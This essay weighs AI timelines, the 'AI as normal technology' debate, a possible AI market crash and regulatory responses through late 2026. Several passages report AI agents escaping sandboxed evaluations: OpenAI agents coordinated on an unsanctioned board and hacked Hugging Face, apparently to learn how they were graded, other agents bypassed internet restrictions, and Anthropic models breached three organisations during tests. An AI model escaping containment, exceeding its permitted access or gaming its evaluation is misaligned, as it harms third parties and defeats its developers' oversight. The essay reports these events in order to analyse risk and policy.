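The critics' main evidence is about the technology. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The critics also cite Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning alone would need about a million times the total computing power used to train xAI's Grok 4 to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. They add that AI has had little visible effect on productivity. In a study of customer-support staff, an AI assistant helped the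 least skilled workers most, while customers became slightly less satisfied with the most skilled.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. An expert can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect someone to find the missing method soon, and "unlikely" might mean a chance of 10 or 20 per cent. Ord's figure covers only reinforcement learning, and developers can also improve models in other ways.

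The evidence from puzzles has weakened the most. In March 2025, GPT-4.5 scored about zero on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, in the standard set-up that the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 per cent with software features that OpenAI had designed. The critics had reasonably said beforehand that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 would not prove that a system was AGI, but they can no longer use the low scores as evidence that AGI is far away.

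Others in the movement replied that even a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI this decade would justify the present effort. But the same money could go towards reducing the danger of nuclear war, and a successful campaign to slow AI would do damage if it held back a harmless technology that could have helped medical research.

### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, listing eleven points of agreement.

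The most important point of agreement concerns strong AGI, which they define as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything those people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries handing over tasks slowly. They also agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. The three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

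Until strong AGI arrives, it will be hard to tell who is right, because high test scores and embarrassing failures are both compatible with either view. Both sides thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and both said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. In the longer run, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, whereas the *AI 2027* team expects developers to fix AI's unreliability within about ten years.

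They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let today's systems run power stations, weapons or government departments on their own. They want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and enough expertise in government to follow what companies are doing. They also agree that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret.

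### The evidence of 2026

US businesses were still taking up AI gradually in 2026. The share using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to responses to the same Census Bureau question cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that pace, it would take a little under five years for half of all firms to use AI. People who use AI may also use it very little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

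These figures fit what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but *AI 2027* also predicted gradual take-up. Its scenario depends on whether AI can automate research inside a few AI companies, which a survey of ordinary firms can't measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested something closer to this by giving AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how long agents will keep falling short.

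Break-ins by AI agents at real organisations are a harder test for the normal view. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says the agents were trying to find out how the evaluation graded them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

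Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment rather than its development. They said organisations would not trust a system with important work until it had behaved well in less important work. If a robot tried to steal paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. But the OpenAI and Anthropic models did their damage during testing, when developers were meant to catch such behaviour.

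The remedies in the same essay hold up better because they address failures of this kind. It recommends giving software access only to what it needs, watching it as it runs, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. That shock led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the worm followed fixed instructions, while the agents worked out a plan together.

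Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between security specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. They have kept their main forecast, and in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades. But he now attaches an explicit condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that speeds up its own improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, though he says he isn't very worried about it.

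### Which measures would also help under early arrival

Audits, accident reporting and whistleblower protection would be at least as useful if transformative AI arrived within five years. They could start working fairly quickly and would make it harder for a company to hide rapid progress or a dangerous failure. Both camps want them, so a funder can support them without deciding how likely early arrival is.

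Better computer security and DNA screening would help too, because a misaligned AI would have to get past many of the same defences as a human attacker. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy precisely because AI is not normal, which makes building these defences even more urgent. *AI 2027* expects controls of this kind to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so on that view their main benefit would be extra time to work on alignment.

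Other measures are too slow. Rebuilding local journalism or replacing old hospital software could easily take ten years. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) proposes directing more AI research towards helping workers and less towards replacing them. That could easily take as long, because a whole research field would have to change its priorities.

Open-weight release gives defenders the same tools as attackers, but it could do harm if transformative AI arrives early, because no one can control a dangerous model once its weights are public. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course if the pair's expectations about AI prove wrong. A government can amend a reporting rule or appoint a new regulator, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

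## The view that a market crash is the moment to restrict AI

Kapoor and Narayanan's plan needs new laws, and AI companies have had the money and influence to fight laws they dislike. Some campaigners expect a market crash to weaken the companies' resistance and want their demands ready before it happens.

### A short period of weakness

In *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, a series of posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, Remmelt (2025) argues that the period after a crash would be an exceptionally good time to win enforceable restrictions on AI. As funding ran out, executives would be busy saving their companies, journalists would turn on firms they used to praise, and politicians would lose interest in what the industry's lobbyists told them.

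The restrictions he has in mind include limits on computing power, curbs on collecting training data from the web, protections for workers, and product liability. In a 2024 discussion, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, he also suggested premarket approval. Developers would have to design each model for stated uses, and independent auditors would check the developers' safety tests.

Remmelt concedes that rules aimed specifically at AGI would be harder to pass after a crash, because the public would doubt that AGI was possible. He would rely instead on people with other complaints, such as environmentalists, artists, badly treated workers and campaigners against deepfakes. Their combined demands could make large general-purpose models hard to develop commercially, even if these groups don't believe in AGI.

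Remmelt thinks it is riskier to wait for a "warning shot", an accident that shows everyone how dangerous AI has become, than to act during a crash. Any accident bad enough to convince governments would mean that models were already very capable, and companies might still win support for supposedly safer versions. He would rather campaign before many people are at risk of dying.

Remmelt (2025) argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that the AI safety community is badly placed to use a crash. He writes that it follows new models closely but pays much less attention to company finances, and that its leading people have taken posts inside institutions, where they advise on making AI safe. He wants donors to fund a movement outside AI safety, led by experienced organisers, and to start early because coalitions take years to build. One reader complained that Remmelt never said in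 the piece how anyone would use a crash. Remmelt replied that the organisers had a plan, which he would summarise in his next post.

The argument assumes that a crash would leave AI companies short of money. When Remmelt wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year. But falling share prices do not always cut off funding. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it went public in November 2026, a month when AI shares were falling steeply, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Governments could also support the companies. Remmelt has said he would reconsider if he saw American support on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised chip factories.

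### What critics of the industry would do with a bust

Other people want to use a crash to change how the technology industry works. In *After the AI Crash*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, Ramzanali (2026) urges Congress to debate reforms before a crisis. He would start with the financial practices that caused the crash. Congress could ban circular equity financing, in which a chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in a customer that then spends the money on its products. Prosecutors would pursue fraud, and the government would turn stranded data centres into a public computing service.

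Ramzanali's larger reforms include a new digital regulator, a ban on advertising based on surveillance, and a "Glass-Steagall for AI". The Glass-Steagall rules of 1933 stopped banks that held deposits from trading in securities. His version would separate the companies that develop AI from those that own data centres.

Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questions whether anyone needs AI on this scale. In *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, she told Hendrix (2025) that small, specialised models often work better, and that people discussing the bubble had not seriously asked why companies needed so many data centres. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June to act before a crisis and stop a bailout that was "arguably already underway".

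A bailout would remove much of the opportunity that Remmelt describes. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, as saying that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. A politician who believed that might respond to a crash by helping AI companies build faster. In Hendrix's *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), Ramzanali says he worries less about a direct payment than about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced government contracts.

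It is unclear how much these reforms would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Ramzanali limits his report to the economic crisis, and none of its eight main proposals is about catastrophic risk. Banning circular financing might delay some large training runs, but he expects other investors to replace part of the money. A public computing service could help university safety researchers, but it would also keep the chips in use. The new regulator would probably be more useful if Congress gave it authority over dangerous models and the staff to assess them.

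### Why Leicht expects a crash to hurt AI safety

In *Bubble Politics*, written after GPT-5's release, Anton Leicht argues that a bubble can burst while AI keeps advancing. Investors have bet on futures that cannot all happen. Some data centres in the United Arab Emirates, for example, will pay off only if a few countries run AI for the whole world, while others depend on every country wanting its own. Once one future looks likely, investors will sell whatever depended on the other. Leading developers would suffer too, but Leicht says most of the money for the next few years of computing power is already committed. Politicians might therefore dismiss AI just as it was becoming more dangerous.

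He expects a crash to do four kinds of political damage. The most effective advocates of taking AI seriously would lose credibility, because they built their reputations on predicting faster progress than others expected, and policymakers keep notes of what people told them. Government support for AI would also look foolish, and environmentalists, trade unions and others who had opposed it would say so.

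A crash would especially hurt the prospects for safety rules. The case for strict rules on catastrophic risk usually depends on believing that AI will progress quickly, and neither American party is naturally inclined to accept it. In Leicht's view, the right dislikes regulation and the left distrusts Silicon Valley's forecasts. Populist attacks on AI would also become more attractive, because the mostly accurate record of serious forecasters has been one of the few things restraining them. *What happens if we have another AI winter* reports that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, similarly expects policy change to become harder for some years after a crash because the issue would seem less urgent.

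Leicht advises the advocates with the most to lose to "do nothing". He thinks it is too late for them to build a record of caution, because sceptics treat every new qualification as a sign that the bubble is about to burst. After a crash, each public appearance would remind people of an advocate's bolder claims, even if she could truthfully say that she had predicted technical progress and never promised that share prices would rise. Leicht would have her stay out of sight until interest in AI recovered.

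If a crash gives reformers only a short opportunity, this advice could leave the people who know most about dangerous models silent while Congress writes the rules. But it applies only to people whose influence depended on bold forecasts. A lawyer who works on product liability can carry on as before, and Remmelt wants outsiders to lead the campaign anyway.

The harder disagreement is over the populist measures themselves. Remmelt welcomes almost any restriction that holds back large models, while Leicht fears that such measures would crowd out more careful policy. Each could be right about different laws. Strict liability for harm might make a developer test more thoroughly, whereas a local ban on data centres might only move them elsewhere.

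### The laws that followed earlier crashes

American financial crashes have led to major laws, though it usually took years.

| Law | Delay | Harm it addressed | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, May 1933 | 3 years 7 months after the crash of October 1929 | Investors bought securities on false or missing information | Disclosure before companies sell securities to the public |
| Securities Exchange Act, June 1934 | 4 years 7 months after the same crash | Market manipulation and heavy borrowing to buy shares | Regular company reports and a new regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
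| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 2 years 4 months after the Nasdaq's peak | Accounting fraud at companies such as Enron and WorldCom | Supervision of auditors; executives certify the accounts |
| Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 1 year 10 months after Lehman Brothers failed | Bank failures, bailouts and abusive mortgages | Closer supervision of large financial firms and a consumer protection bureau |

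Falling prices alone did not produce Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress did little in the first year and a half after the dot-com bubble burst, but it acted within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy, and President George W. Bush signed the law five weeks after WorldCom admitted to false accounts. The other three laws came after a change of president. Crashes also usually lead to less legislation than these cases suggest. In October 1987, American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day, and the main results were rules for halting trading and a modest law in 1990.

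All four laws dealt with harm that had already happened. Dodd-Frank came closest to anticipating a new danger, because it set up a council of regulators to look for emerging threats to the financial system and made large banks plan for their own failure. But Congress passed it just after a banking crisis, to prevent another. And as Ramzanali points out, Silicon Valley Bank was not on the council's list of important institutions when it failed in 2023. None of this suggests that Congress would respond to an AI crash by passing rules to prevent an AI takeover that most members had come to think impossible.

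Some of the methods would carry over, however. Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened outside audits and protected employees who reported fraud, and Dodd-Frank added rewards for whistleblowers. A law against misleading investors in AI could provide the audits and whistleblower protection that both sides of the "normal technology" debate want, and lawmakers might extend it to false claims about safety. Advocates could support such a law without asking anyone to believe a forecast about AGI.

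The case for preparing early is stronger. The drafters of the 1933 act borrowed from British company law and existing state laws. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, then chair of the SEC, tried to restrict the consulting work that auditors did for the companies they checked, and Sarbanes-Oxley banned much of it two years later. Ramzanali told Hendrix that Congress created the consumer bureau in Dodd-Frank partly because Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency before the crisis. Five years after the crisis, reformers were still developing other ideas, such as banking at post offices. *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now* likewise blames the slow response to 2008 on a lack of ready proposals.

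### After AI shares fell in November 2026

The fall in AI shares in November 2026 was an awkward test of these theories because the political events came before it. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and shares plunged two days later as investors began to fear a crackdown on AI, according to KIOS's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, had already presented a resolution against bailouts on 28 October. The resolution would leave failing companies to go bankrupt, but it is nonbinding.

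Opposition to a rescue grew as shares fell. On 20 November, Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'* (2026) reported that watchdog groups had called on lawmakers to rule one out. Three days later, Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) said that Schiff, a California Democrat, planned to become the first senator to introduce a resolution against AI bailouts.

Meanwhile, the Senate had passed a bill to speed up permits for energy projects and data centres, and on 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call such measures a covert bailout in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. That label is contentious because the bill does not explicitly give AI companies public money, but the industry clearly still had political support in Washington while its shares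 were falling.

Proposals on AI safety also advanced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety and innovation that plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and inform Congress. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted the government to have the power to halt the release of models that posed a catastrophic risk.

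Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI and called for thorough testing by outside evaluators. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, opposed the committee but hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

Leicht expected a crash to discredit safety rules, and Remmelt expected it to make rules on AGI harder to pass. Neither had happened by the start of December. But this time the market fell partly in reaction to the prospect of regulation, and only months after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, so politicians had little reason to conclude that AI was a fad. A crash that followed a year of disappointing models could still have the effects Leicht fears.

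The proposals also face a president, Donald Trump, who has repeatedly said AI needs little regulation. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need there. Lau and colleagues put the party's House total at 259 or more. To override a veto with every member voting, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House. Without them, a bill Trump opposed would have to wait for a new president in January 2029, a little over two years after the market's fall. Sarbanes-Oxley took roughly as long after the Nasdaq's peak.

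## How likely a stall or a long wait is

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known people with short timelines, still leaves about a one in four chance of waiting ten years or more for AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's published forecast by American presidential term. The forecast gives a 28 per cent chance that such AI arrives by January 2029, when the next president takes office, 35 per cent that it arrives in the following term, 13 per cent in the term after that, and 24 per cent that it has not arrived by January 2037.

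### What the forecasts leave for after 2040

Kokotajlo's median is 2030, and he puts about 10 per cent on a date after 2050 or never. His chance of arrival after 2040 must therefore lie between 10 and 24 per cent. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent range from three years to a hundred, which implies a chance of a little under half that it arrives after 2040.

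In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, had a median forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900 forecasters. Such a system must do more than office work. It must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The median for "weakly general AI", which has a less demanding definition, was August 2028.

The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) expected it in 2047. But both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it existed. Together, the experts'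 answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, a 40 per cent chance between 2050 and 2100, and a 20 per cent chance that it comes later or never. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median | Chance left for after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 10–24% |
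| Metaculus | "First general AI system", including some robotics | October 2032 | Under half; the median alone says no more |
| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | A little under half |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Over 60% |

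Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. A single profession that is hard to automate could delay AGI on the institute's test, while Ord's threshold depends on what AI does to the world. He told Wiblin that a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who still couldn't run Apple. It might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to gain the experience for senior work. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give dates a decade apart.

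None of these forecasters has a record accurate enough to settle the question. The institute warned in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. On Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI once fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. A crowd estimate that can change so much so quickly is weak evidence about the 2040s. Still, all the forecasts that give enough detail leave at least a 10 per cent probability for after 2040, which is too much to ignore in planning.

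### Why the odds per year could fall after 2030

These forecasts have long tails partly because AI's inputs are growing at a rate that nobody expects to last. A thousandfold increase in the computing power used to train a model takes 4.3 years if that power grows fivefold a year, but 17 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

Suppose transformative AI needs some unknown amount of compute, and each tenfold increase has a 15 per cent chance of being enough if the previous ones were not. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years and the chance of arrival is about 11 per cent a year, compared with 5.7 years and about 3 per cent a year if compute grows 1.5-fold. If fivefold growth lasted from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 and then dropped to 1.5-fold, there would be a 48 per cent chance that transformative AI had still not arrived by the end of 2040. That chance would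 be 20 per cent if fivefold growth somehow continued throughout.

The 15 per cent figure is only illustrative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, argues that compute-based forecasts assume a link between computing power and AGI without demonstrating it. Better algorithms may matter more than hardware, and outsiders cannot easily predict them when companies keep their techniques secret.

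Algorithms might slow down too, however, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model METR's time horizon as a function of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The algorithms, in turn, improve at a rate that depends on how fast the compute for experiments grows. The result is

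future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend would suggest. Harder milestones slip further because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

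To test their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose training method stays the same as compute increases. The time horizon rose with compute at similar rates in both, although the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They do not consider this evidence decisive. Their model also assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself rapidly without more chips. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, about twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. Unless compute also began growing twice as fast, something besides compute was driving the acceleration.

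Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures Project, also expects compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the later part of its forecast over more years.

### Money, power, chips and data

Large technology companies' capital spending cannot keep growing as fast as it did in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up 77 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Three more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of current annual US output. Based on a similar calculation, Kokotajlo expects progress to taper off if AI has not transformed the economy by 2030.

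Scaling seems to reach its physical limits at around the same time. Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be technically feasible by 2030. A run far beyond that could need more than 40 per cent of US electricity and more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could realistically make. In September 2026, the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's data, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly that of one nuclear reactor.

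Training data may already be scarce. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and press reports said OpenAI was disappointed with it. One possible reason, raised in Ord's 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, is that companies had used up most of the good text. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, which generates its own training material wherever software can check the answer. This gets around the shortage in programming and mathematics but helps much less in diplomacy or management.

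### Ord's case that scaling gives poor returns

In the same interview, Ord argued that scaling was always less efficient than it looked. Halving a model's remaining error in predicting the next word of a text takes about a million times as much compute, because the error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Companies have managed one such halving, and he doubts that they could afford many more.

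They have also improved results by letting a model "think" for longer before it answers. Ord objects that customers pay for this improvement every time they use it. If longer thinking provides an ability that would otherwise have needed 10,000 times as much initial training, an AI worker that might have cost $1 an hour could cost $10,000 an hour. He gives the example of an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, which wrote about as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

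Small reductions in error have come with large gains in what models can do, so the error figure doesn't show that abilities will stop growing. The cost of reasoning has also fallen quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's model scored 98 per cent at 52 cents per task on ARC-AGI-1, the series of puzzles that had been so expensive to solve with o3. Ord had expected falling prices, rather than the end of a training run, to determine when society felt the effect of a new ability. On that view, poor returns could delay transformative AI by some years, but would delay it by decades only if prices also stopped falling.

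### The record to late 2026

No stall had begun by the autumn of 2026. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was nearly 16 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch gave as the trend since September 2024.

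METR's time horizon estimates rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The measure can therefore no longer show whether progress in the best models is stalling or accelerating.

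Other tests have become too easy in the same way. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. On ARC-AGI-3, where Astra did so well in September, the best score in March was about 0.5 per cent.

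This record makes a long wait caused by scaling no longer working less likely than it seemed in 2025, just after GPT-4.5 disappointed. It is much weaker evidence about how far away transformative AI is, because the tests are mostly clear problems whose answers software can check, and nobody knows what score on Epoch's index would correspond to an AI that could take over.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

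If AI can do enough of the research, slower growth in money and chips might matter much less. The 2026 review describes a model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation speeds up later progress, so that full automation could follow within a few years. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although its own models made the ratings.

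The AI Futures Project extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI multiplied their speed by a factor of 2, and that this factor minus one doubled every five months. He expects an "automated coder" when the factor reaches about 20, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Getting from 2 to 20 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the factor is only 1.04 today, it takes about 44 months. He treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound because it is the bottom of METR's measured range.

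Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Brendan Halstead used the group's full model and got a probability of about 70 per cent by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. He therefore gives a 20 per cent chance that an automated coder, which is only a step towards transformative AI, takes more than eight years. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so an estimate of the chance of a long wait also has to include the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

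The evidence from finished work is less impressive than the evidence from code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", but people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that ran for four to eight hours (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

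Epoch's index has not risen noticeably faster since AI began writing most of Anthropic's code. AI's help may still be too small to show, or it may be offsetting the growing difficulty of each further improvement. In the second case, AI assistance might prevent a stall without causing an intelligence explosion.

Ord finds it credible that self-improvement could cause an intelligence explosion, but he thinks it probably won't. He told Wiblin that mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation, and that calculators took over all of it without causing a singularity. The comparison is limited because a calculator can't help design a better calculator. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 75 per cent chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge work to being smarter than the top human geniuses in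 90 per cent of fields. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that the transition takes a decade or more.

### The market fall of November 2026

An investment bust seemed to have started in November 2026. On 5 November, Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost 9.3 per cent of its value. That left it worth $4.39 trillion, down from a record $5.78 trillion on 6 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. On 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28 per cent and lost the last of its gains for the year. The broader S&P 500 fell for the seventh day running, its longest losing streak since 2020, according to Associated Press figures in Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

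Some published figures for the fall in tech stocks are larger than the latest prices support. In The National Memo's *The AI Bubble Is Now Deflating Fast*, the economist Dean Baker put Nvidia more than $2.5 trillion below its peak, which would be a fall of about 43 per cent. By 1 December, Nvidia was about 34 per cent below its record close, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). That is a loss of just under $2 trillion. An NDTV Profit opinion column (2026) put the Nasdaq about 18 per cent below its high. By 3 December, the index was again up for the year, by 6.6 per cent, according to closing figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 12/3/2026* (2026).

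Reuters linked the fall to circular financing, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections. Investors also doubted whether companies would earn enough from their spending on infrastructure. These are reasons to think AI shares were overpriced or politics had become riskier, but they aren't evidence that models had stopped improving.

The fall could still slow AI progress if it left companies unable to pay for computing power, but they were still finding money in early December. Anthropic's shares briefly dropped below their $83 offer price in late November but reached $110.76 on 1 December, and one developer of frontier models had just signed a $7.2 billion data-centre lease. Choe (2026) reported for the Associated Press that AI shares were recovering a little more of their losses.

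But borrowing was getting more expensive. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was above 5 per cent, and traders almost fully expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends mixed; Nvidia weighs on Nasdaq*. Baker notes that Oracle's bonds were already trading at junk-level yields. Oracle is a large data-centre company without a hugely profitable second business to fall back on, and companies like that would probably have to cut their building plans well before Google or Microsoft did. In early December, a bust had not happened, but it was more likely than it had been in September.

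### Slowing down on purpose

Companies deliberately slowed some work in 2026, for weeks at a time. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then stopped most training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

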